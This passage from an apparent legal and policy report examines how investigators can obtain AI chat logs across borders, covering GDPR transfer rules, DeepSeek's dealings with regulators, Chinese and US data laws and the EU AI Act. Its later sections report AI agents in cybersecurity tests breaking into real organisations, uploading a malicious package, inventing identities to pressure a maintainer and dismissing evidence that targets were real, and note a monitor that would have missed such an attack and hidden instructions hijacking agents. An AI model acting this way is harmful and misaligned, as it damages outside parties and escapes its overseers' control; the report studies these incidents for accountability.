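The framework was still valid in late 2026, with more than 3,700 participants, but it faced two kinds of challenge. One was an appeal by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to overturn that judgment and annul the Commission's decision. He objects to American intelligence agencies' bulk collection of data and questions the independence of the US body that hears Europeans' complaints about it. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November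 2026, when Duball reported on the case in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

The other challenge comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, which upheld President Trump's removal without cause of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy group noyb counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC and concludes that the framework has collapsed. Noyb's honorary chair, Max Schrems, brought the cases that invalidated both of the framework's predecessors and was preparing another case. The European Data Protection Board asked the Commission in July to review the framework.

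American and European officials told a conference in November that they were not worried. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce said the FTC could still enforce the promises companies had made. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. Both may be right about how the framework works from day to day, but good enforcement would not resolve noyb's objection that the FTC is no longer independent.

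None of this affects the institute, which couldn't use the framework anyway. After an annulment, companies that send logs between their own European and American offices would have to rely on the safeguards in Article 46, which Klingvall said the ruling does not affect.

### Safeguards under Article 46

Article 46 lets a company send data to a country without an adequacy decision if another safeguard protects it. Most companies use standard contractual clauses, a model contract that the Commission has approved. If the institute signed one, it would have to give the German users rights they could enforce against it and accept the jurisdiction of a European court. A US federal agency would be unlikely to agree, and might not have the authority to. Binding corporate rules work only within a group of companies. Codes of conduct and certification also require the recipient to make enforceable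 commitments, so they would pose much the same problem.

Public authorities have two further options. The first is a binding agreement between states that contains its own safeguards. It can provide for transfers directly from a company to a foreign authority, but the Board knew of few such agreements. Its example was the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which would not help the institute.

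The second is an administrative arrangement, which is not a treaty and needn't be legally binding. Financial supervisors regularly need personal data from each other, for example to find out who was behind a suspicious trade in another country. After the GDPR took effect, they needed a lawful way to keep exchanging it, so European and foreign securities regulators drafted a common administrative arrangement. The Board approved the draft in its Opinion 4/2019.

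Under the arrangement, a supervisor may use the data only for its regulatory work, must keep it secure and may pass it on only under set conditions. People can ask to see or correct their data, within limits that protect investigations, and can seek redress. If a foreign supervisor stops honouring the terms, the European one can suspend transfers to it. Because the text isn't binding, Article 46 requires a privacy regulator to authorise it, so someone outside finance can check it.

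This is the best precedent for AI regulators who want to share logs without waiting for a treaty. It would not fix the problem with the institute's letter, however, because the arrangement is between public authorities and the Irish company is not one. A European authority would have to obtain the conversations first.

The EU's AI Office is the obvious candidate if the company provides a general-purpose model. It could demand the relevant conversations and pass them to the American institute under an arrangement modelled on the financial one. Because the AI Office is an EU body, it follows a separate data protection regulation with similar rules, and would need authorisation from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions.

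The parallel with finance is imperfect because a securities regulator has legal powers, secrecy rules and decades of practice in helping its counterparts, whereas a safety institute may have none of these. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities that have agreed to protect it, but an institute that only tests models may not count as a regulatory authority. The US government might have to give the institute a clearer legal status or choose another agency to receive the logs.

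### The exceptions in Article 49

Article 49 allows transfers without an adequacy decision or safeguard in a few specific situations. The EDPB says these exceptions must be read narrowly and are mainly for occasional transfers that do not repeat.

Some of the exceptions don't apply here. The users won't give explicit consent, and their contracts with the chatbot company don't require it to write to an American institute. The exception for public registers doesn't help because chat logs aren't in one. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person whose data is sent is physically or legally unable to consent. It might cover an abducted child's chats, but not those of 500 users who are free to refuse consent.

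The exception for legal claims requires a connection to actual or likely proceedings, and the institute isn't planning any. The exception would fit the New York case better. The Board's 2018 guidelines on Article 49 accept that it can cover evidence for American lawsuits, but advise companies to consider first whether de-identified data would be enough. The 20 million de-identified logs roughly follow that advice, though it is hard to see why a transfer was necessary for a claim if almost all of the conversations were unrelated to it.

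Important reasons of public interest look more promising for the institute. EU or national law has to recognise the interest, so an American interest in safer models isn't enough. Preventing attacks on computer systems probably qualifies, because EU law treats it as a serious aim. If the 500 users were about to attack hospitals and the institute could help stop them, the company could make a good case for one urgent transfer. A standing agreement to send the institute every suspicious account would be much harder to justify.

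As a last resort, the GDPR allows a transfer for the company's "compelling legitimate interests". The transfer must not be repetitive, may concern only a limited number of people and needs suitable safeguards. The GDPR sets no maximum number of people, and 500 users might be few enough for a service with millions. But the company has to inform both the Irish privacy regulator and the users, and telling the users could ruin the investigation.

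So the institute will not get all the conversations with names attached, though it might get a small selection in an emergency. To get such logs regularly, it would need an arrangement with a European authority. It could instead ask for anonymized data. If the company can make it impossible for anyone to identify the users, the request falls outside the GDPR.

### Does the GDPR block sharing or only demand preparation?

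Lawyers disagree about how much room the GDPR leaves for US preservation orders. The law firm Kennedys takes the stricter view. Its *OpenAI and the cross-border data dilemma* calls American preservation duties and European erasure rights legally incompatible, and finds that the GDPR's exceptions offer too little relief. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that foreign blocking statutes and privacy laws do not automatically bind American courts, so a company can face a penalty whichever law it follows.

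Dechert's *Disclosing Personal Data to Non-EU Authorities* (2024) reads the Board's draft guidelines more permissively, as allowing companies in principle to answer a foreign authority even without an agreement, provided they comply with the rest of the GDPR. The final guidelines kept that position. On this view, the GDPR requires a company to work out in advance what it may send, to whom and under which safeguards, and the financial supervisors show that a whole sector can do this.

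The two views partly address different situations. Kennedys is considering a company that has just received a sweeping order from an American judge and has no time to negotiate. That company faces a real conflict, and OpenAI's vague answer about the GDPR suggests that it had no good option. A regulator planning for future incidents has more choices.

The second view seems closer to the truth for AI safety work, but the institute would need more than the word "preparation" suggests. The Irish company can write a disclosure policy and practise removing names, but it can't create an arrangement between governments or give an American institute legal powers. Until somebody does, the GDPR will in practice stop most of what the institute wants, even though it contains a route that would allow much of it.

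The company also can't simply stockpile conversations in the meantime. The Board's guidelines, citing a 2023 judgment against Meta, say that a business can't rely on legitimate interests to collect and store personal data as a precaution, just to give it to police on request, if this is unrelated to its own activities. The company may keep flagged chats for as long as it needs them to protect its own service. If the arrangement with the Americans takes three years to negotiate, the conversations that prompted it will probably have been deleted by then.

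## DeepSeek and records held in China

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had no office in the European Union when its chatbot became popular in January 2025, and it stored users' conversations in China. Privacy regulators in Europe and South Korea soon wrote to the company, mostly to ask how it handled personal data. They did not ask for particular users' conversations, so these cases are only indirect evidence about access to logs, although a company that won't describe its records is unlikely to hand them over.

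### Italy's questions and DeepSeek's reply

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, wrote to two DeepSeek companies on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data they collected, where they got it, why they used it and whether they stored it in China.

DeepSeek answered the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies said they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could log in. It rejected DeepSeek's argument because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy and treated the uninformative reply as a failure to cooperate.

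The Garante learned from DeepSeek's public privacy policy that the company stored the data in China. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of the regulators' actions, reports that the ban was still in force a year later. The study also found no public result from a request that Ireland's privacy regulator sent on 29 January.

The Greek regulator had more success with a much smaller demand. On 21 May it ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, and a week later the company named Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The appointment gave European regulators a contact for DeepSeek but did not give them any records.

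Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers, opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek allegedly failed to warn users that its chatbot might produce false information. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments. DeepSeek had earlier told the Garante that it was not in the Italian market, but it agreed to warn users in Italian. Adding a warning under a chat window is much easier than giving access to company records, so this case doesn't show how DeepSeek would respond to a request for logs.

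### South Korea's findings

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent questions to the company's headquarters in China and sought its cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. DeepSeek admitted that it had not sufficiently considered Korean privacy law. On 15 February it withdrew the app from Korean app stores at the regulator's suggestion, though existing users could keep using it.

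The PIPC published findings on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking or telling the users. One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, had received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices. Volcano belongs to the same group as TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The PIPC replied that this did not require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

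Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the PIPC's estimate that the transfers may have affected about 1.5 million users. The service had about 50,000 users a day for a month, so the estimate seems to count people again each day they returned, and the true number was probably lower.

The PIPC obtained more than the Garante did because DeepSeek cooperated with it. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said the company "submitted documentation on overseas transfers" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025)). Such documents would help an investigator trace a harmful conversation, because they show that a second company may hold a copy of the prompt. But the PIPC also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano. That was sensible for protecting users'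 privacy, but it would have destroyed evidence if a safety investigation had needed those prompts.

DeepSeek returned to Korean app stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after withdrawing. Christakis and Raj say it accepted the PIPC's recommendations, while The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them in part.

### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

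On 6 May 2025 Berlin's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The companies had to review the app but did not have to remove it, and both kept it.

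Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains a weakness in Berlin's legal argument. The regulator relied on the GDPR's rules for transfers abroad, but according to the European Data Protection Board, those rules do not apply when a company outside the EU collects data directly from users inside it. DeepSeek's app sends German users' input directly to China, with no European company in between. DeepSeek would still have to obey the GDPR's other rules, including those on security.

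The dispute was about data going into China, so a win for Berlin would not have brought any logs back to Germany. In January, the security firm Wiz had already found a database that DeepSeek had accidentally left open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million lines of chat histories and secret keys.

### Why South Korea got more cooperation

Christakis and Raj attribute the difference mainly to leverage. The PIPC had previously ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European market. They add that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was answering regulators in many countries at once.

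The regulators also asked for different things. DeepSeek could satisfy Korea by cutting off one supplier, translating its privacy policy and adding some controls. Berlin wanted it to stop storing German users' data in China or show that the data was as safe there as in the EU, and a company can't change the powers of the Chinese state. This difference doesn't explain the reply to Italy, because DeepSeek could have answered the Garante's questions in a letter but preferred to give up its place in the Italian app stores. Leverage seems to be the right explanation in that case. A safety investigator from a country whose market DeepSeek can do without should expect the same response.

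### What Chinese law forbids

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), also from 2021, applies the same rule to personal information. Both articles require the authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, but neither sets a deadline for approval.

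The user's nationality makes no difference. If an Italian's chat is on a server in Hangzhou, DeepSeek needs approval before it can give the chat to the Italian police. It probably needs approval to give chats to foreign privacy regulators too, because the Chinese term for law enforcement normally includes administrative agencies that enforce the law. It is less clear whether DeepSeek needs approval to give them to an AI safety institute with no enforcement powers.

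The authorities can fine a company that breaks Article 36 up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious. They can also close the business and fine the managers responsible. The PIPL allows much larger fines, of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

China does not appear to have published a penalty under either article. Chinese companies have cited these laws in American lawsuits to avoid producing documents, but judges have often ordered them to do so anyway, relying on the Supreme Court's 1987 decision about blocking statutes.

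These rules are separate from data localization. The PIPL requires some companies to keep personal information in China, but only information they collected or generated there, so that requirement does not oblige DeepSeek to store an Italian user's chats in China. Since March 2024, China has also exempted personal data collected abroad from its usual export procedures, as long as the company did not mix in Chinese users' data or other protected data. DeepSeek could probably return a Korean user's chats to that user without much paperwork, but it would still need approval under Article 41 to send them to the Korean police.

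### What DeepSeek argued instead

DeepSeek cited neither article in its reported answers to these regulators. It told Italy that European law did not apply to it. It told South Korea that it had sent prompts to Volcano for technical reasons and had neglected Korean law. It then supplied documents to South Korea.

Those documents are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Article 36, since the Data Security Law defines data as any recorded information. Perhaps the Chinese authorities approved the disclosure, or DeepSeek wrote new answers and did not regard them as stored data. Or it may have decided that the authorities would not object to a company explaining itself to a privacy regulator. The public reports don't settle this, but they do show that a Chinese company can give a foreign regulator useful information about its systems even with these laws in force.

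A request for the conversations themselves would be more likely to trigger the blocking rules. Suppose a French judge sends DeepSeek a European Production Order for a user's chats. DeepSeek could object that Article 41 forbids it to comply, and a French court would have to weigh the conflict. The court might uphold the order but could do little to enforce it in China.

### China's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

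In September 2026 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began investigating whether Chinese users' data had reached an American company. On 10 September Anthropic had published a report accusing seven Chinese AI companies of relaying their customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers and improve their own models. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the campaigns totalled about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them.

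The regulator summoned all seven companies but concentrated on DeepSeek and another developer, Moonshot AI, because of examples in Anthropic's report. According to ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026), some of the requests came from real users who did not know that Claude was answering them, and included information about military facilities. Officials questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on any penalty by 22 September.

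The episode gives investigators another possible place to look for a log. If someone planned a crime with Moonshot's chatbot that summer, Anthropic may have kept a copy of the conversation in the United States, where Chinese blocking rules don't prevent disclosure. But Anthropic may not have known who the user was. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, so the account details would lead to Moonshot rather than the user.

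The investigation may also make Chinese companies more cautious, even though it concerns data apparently sent to a competitor for commercial reasons, which is very different from helping a foreign safety agency. An employee in Hangzhou who has just seen the regulator question colleagues about data going to America will probably want written permission before sending any more.

### The American rule on bulk sensitive data

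A US Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, restricts data going the other way. Since April 2025, it has limited certain deals that would give China or five other countries, including Russia and Iran, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. It also covers deals with companies and people closely connected to those countries.

The rule applies above set quantities, counted over 12 months. For health or financial data the threshold is more than 10,000 people, and for precise location data it is more than 1,000 devices. A collection of chatbot logs could easily pass the health threshold, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses. Unlike the GDPR, the rule covers even fully anonymised data.

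The rule prohibits data brokerage, which means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal. It allows employment, investment and supplier contracts only if the company follows federal security requirements. An American AI company that traded logs with a Chinese one might be engaged in brokerage, but one that gave a Chinese agency a few conversations to stop an attack, and got nothing in return, probably would not be. The definition of brokerage also excludes data that the recipient collects directly from the people it describes, so the rule does not stop Americans from typing their medical histories into DeepSeek's app.

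The rule exempts the US government's official business, activities under an agreement with the US government, and transactions that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises. It also exempts some ordinary business, such as financial services, telecommunications and drug approvals. The Justice Department can license a transaction that would otherwise break the rule. The rule has no general exemption for AI safety research, so a company that wanted to share a large set of logs with Chinese researchers would need to qualify for one of these exemptions or get a licence.

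### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that month. Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident, named the officials who would receive reports or said whether reports should include logs. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

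Both countries' rules mainly restrict companies, so they would be much less of an obstacle if the governments sent the records themselves. The American rule exempts official business. Article 36 forbids Chinese companies to send records without approval, but a Chinese ministry that wanted to send a log could approve it.

| Record | From the United States to China | From China to the United States |
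|---|---|---|
| Description of an incident, without user data | Allowed, unless it contains classified or export-controlled information | A company needs approval if the recipient is a law enforcement body; state secrets rules also apply |
| Test transcript | Outside the bulk data rule if it contains no real person's data; export controls may apply | As above, though a company might be able to send it to a testing institute without approval under Article 36 |
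| A few users' logs | Usually below the bulk thresholds, but the Stored Communications Act may stop the company | Approval needed for police or regulators; other recipients must meet the PIPL's export conditions |
| Logs of many thousands of users | A government transfer is exempt; a commercial deal may need a licence | Government approval, and possibly a security review |
| Safety records | Depends on whether they quote or identify users | The same rules as for logs if they identify users; otherwise as for test transcripts |

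The channel would therefore work best for warnings. If an American AI agent started attacking power companies, the US government could tell China which model was responsible and how to recognise and block its traffic, without sending anyone's conversations. China could do the same for a Chinese model. A joint investigation into why the agent did it would be harder, because it would need detailed logs, which both governments have reasons to withhold. The logs might, for example, reveal a security flaw that the other side could exploit.

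The US government would also have to obtain the log before sending it, and nothing announced about the channel relaxes the Stored Communications Act's limits on obtaining it.

An earlier agreement suggests that China will sometimes open sensitive records if the stakes are high enough. For more than a decade, American regulators could not properly inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In a 2020 law, Congress threatened to remove those companies from US stock exchanges. The two countries reached a deal in August 2022, and US inspectors read the audit papers in Hong Kong that autumn. An agreement on AI logs could also let inspectors read records in a set place, but the United States would need an incentive to offer or a penalty to threaten.

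### Open-weight models and missing logs

Anyone can download the weights (trained parameters) of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it on their own computers. As Christakis points out, the prompts then stay with the organisation running the model and do not go to DeepSeek. If the accounting firm in Lyon runs an agent this way and has set its software to keep a log, the log is in Lyon. A French production order can reach it, and Chinese law does not apply to it. If the firm rents the model from a cloud company, the investigator should ask that company for the log, because DeepSeek does not hold it in either case.

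Open weights also let investigators run the model themselves and try to reproduce what went wrong. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US AI safety institute, tested DeepSeek's models this way and published the results in October 2025. In simulated environments, hidden instructions made an agent built on DeepSeek V3.1 send phishing emails in 48% of tests, compared with none for OpenAI's GPT-5. Because the institute ran the tests itself, it didn't need to ask DeepSeek for transcripts. Such tests can show that a model is easy to hijack, which would help in Lyon, but not what the firm's agent read on the day it sent the files.

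Investigators may find it hard even to identify the model an agent uses. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered US civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built with them. Those tools are hard to track, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026). Other developers have published more than 1,000 models derived from R1, and security researchers found some versions that can run arbitrary code when loaded. An investigator therefore needs the exact file the firm used, because a fresh copy from DeepSeek might behave normally.

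## The 2026 agent break-ins and the EU's requests for information

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked outside organisations. The logs of these attacks are mostly test transcripts, so privacy law and the Stored Communications Act should matter much less than they did for the Tumbler Ridge chats. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents, and in early December it was still assessing their replies.

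### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the first break-in itself and described it later that week in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it did not know which model the agent used or who was running it. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

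Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted AI models to help analyse it. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

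OpenAI held the rest of the evidence, including the agents' written reasoning and their messages to each other. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers. One OpenAI team had already seen agents reach the internet in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue.

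The two companies took several days to discover that their records concerned the same incident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had used, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The delay arose because neither company knew that the other held matching records, although no law had kept them from comparing logs.

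OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), it then contributed to a 23-page report that Hugging Face published later that month. On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a full technical report, a dated timeline and short extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages. These accounts do not make clear whether Hugging Face ever received complete transcripts. The agents had also entered systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account on a service that OpenAI did not name.

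### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environments, built by the contractor Irregular, were connected to the internet by mistake.

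Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) three days later, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. In one attack, the model accessed several hundred rows of real data in a database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it before the repository removed it about an hour later.

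The review had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious.

By September Anthropic had notified all the affected parties. It gave the repository's operators technical details to help them recognise the attack, but it has not said that it gave anyone outside METR the full set of transcripts. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript. In July it said it was withholding the others for now to protect the organisations involved.

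### The British institute's test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident on 28 July, when its own security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. It stopped the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

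In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. AISI found no resulting harm.

This time AISI, a British government institute, held the log that the American developers needed. Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts too. AISI also told GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, what the agents had done. AISI and GitHub together removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted.

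### What a log can settle about a model's conduct

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as a simulation. In September Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

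The Mythos 5 transcript covers almost 1,900 actions and leaves little doubt about what the model did. It looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one, found an email provider that the repository accepted, and uploaded the package. It then entered a security company's database using credentials from one of the systems that had installed the package. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

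To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also edited the transcript at several points and let Mythos 5 continue from there. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to say so, but hardly changed what it did. It gave up the original upload only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the reruns.

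The reruns also made another model's behavior look less reassuring. This internal research model had broken into a company's systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real, but in most reruns it kept attacking. A log of one run can't show whether the model would usually stop.

OpenAI also compared many runs and found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their improvised message board during the attack came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. No single transcript would have shown this pattern, which supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks helped drive the agents to look for answers elsewhere.

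An investigator with only the Mythos 5 transcript could check Anthropic's timeline but could not repeat its experiments, which require the same version of the model. Taking the model's reasoning at face value would also be a mistake, since one of Anthropic's new automated monitors would have missed the attack because it treated the model's statements that the environment was simulated as true. Anthropic used AI models to classify many of the results and could not check them all by hand, which is a good reason to let outsiders test its conclusions.

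### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, just after these disclosures and a year after the rules began to apply. From that date, the Commission could investigate companies, order them to correct problems and fine them, as Tech Policy Press explains. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

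The first reported requests for information came within about five weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that it had asked some developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name them. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

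On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. The Commission's panel of independent scientific experts met the same day to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) gave more detail on 14 October. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. That account appears in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which also quotes Virkkunen saying the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". It is unclear whether these were the requests she had confirmed in September or a later set.

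On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission had wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

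The press reports describe the topics of the requests but not which records, if any, the AI Office sought. Nothing public shows that it asked for a transcript or that either company refused to provide one. Four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the AI Office had not opened a formal case, but the reports don't attribute the delay to data localization or transfer rules. The AI Office seems to have spent much of that time asking informally, finding the answers inadequate and asking again.

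### What the AI Act lets the AI Office demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires from providers of general-purpose models, and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission must explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and the provider must answer.

Although the article does not mention logs, a transcript of a model attacking a company would seem to qualify as additional information if the AI Office can explain why it needs the transcript. The Office would find it much harder to justify demanding all 481 million of Anthropic's transcripts.

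Article 91 probably applies to raw test transcripts held in California, although no court has yet confirmed this. The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and a provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there.

The AI Office has to rely on penalties to obtain logs held in a Californian data centre, because it can't send inspectors there to collect them. If a company ignores a request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU if the company breaches the Act or the model poses a serious risk.

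If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give that access and how the Commission chooses its experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

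Article 92 covers access to models but doesn't clearly cover old logs. Experts who obtained the Mythos 5 transcripts under Article 91 and the model under Article 92 could repeat some of Anthropic's reruns. They would learn far more that way than from either the transcripts or the model alone.

Under Article 78, officials must protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. A company therefore cannot easily refuse a request just because a transcript is confidential. The article would probably also stop the AI Office from passing the transcript to a European company that the agent had attacked.

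### Incident reports and log-keeping

Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines that run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

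The report should describe the chain of events and, as far as possible, analyse the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. The company must keep the relevant documentation for at least five years, but it can meet the reporting duty by describing what happened, without attaching the transcript.

It is debatable whether the summer's break-ins were serious incidents under the Act. Its definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Stolen credentials and a few hundred database rows may not be enough. But the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which suggests that its drafters expected some break-ins to count. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so if that deadline applied, it had to report them by 29 July, a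 day before it told the public. Press accounts don't establish whether it reported them in time.

The AI Act has explicit rules on logs only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically. The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. National authorities can demand the provider's logs by making a reasoned request. Providers must also report serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days.

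These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Even then, they would probably not help the Lyon investigator, because an agent that handles an accounting firm's email is unlikely to be a high-risk system. If the firm used the agent to choose between job applicants, the firm would have to keep the logs, and a French authority would have a clear right to request the provider's logs.

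### Does the AI Act cover research and testing?

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. Another exemption covers models made and used solely for scientific research. Lawyers cited in the Euronews report argue that the summer's incidents are therefore outside the Act.

The facts give them a good deal of support. Anthropic's incidents happened during tests it regularly runs before releasing models, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. There is also a practical argument for leaving tests alone, because the Act depends on developers looking for dangerous behaviour, and a company that expects a fine for what it finds has less reason to search its old transcripts or publish the results.

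The Commission seems to be considering a narrower theory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Including development would make little sense if the duty covered nothing before release. The companies could answer that the duty applies only to models that eventually reach the market.

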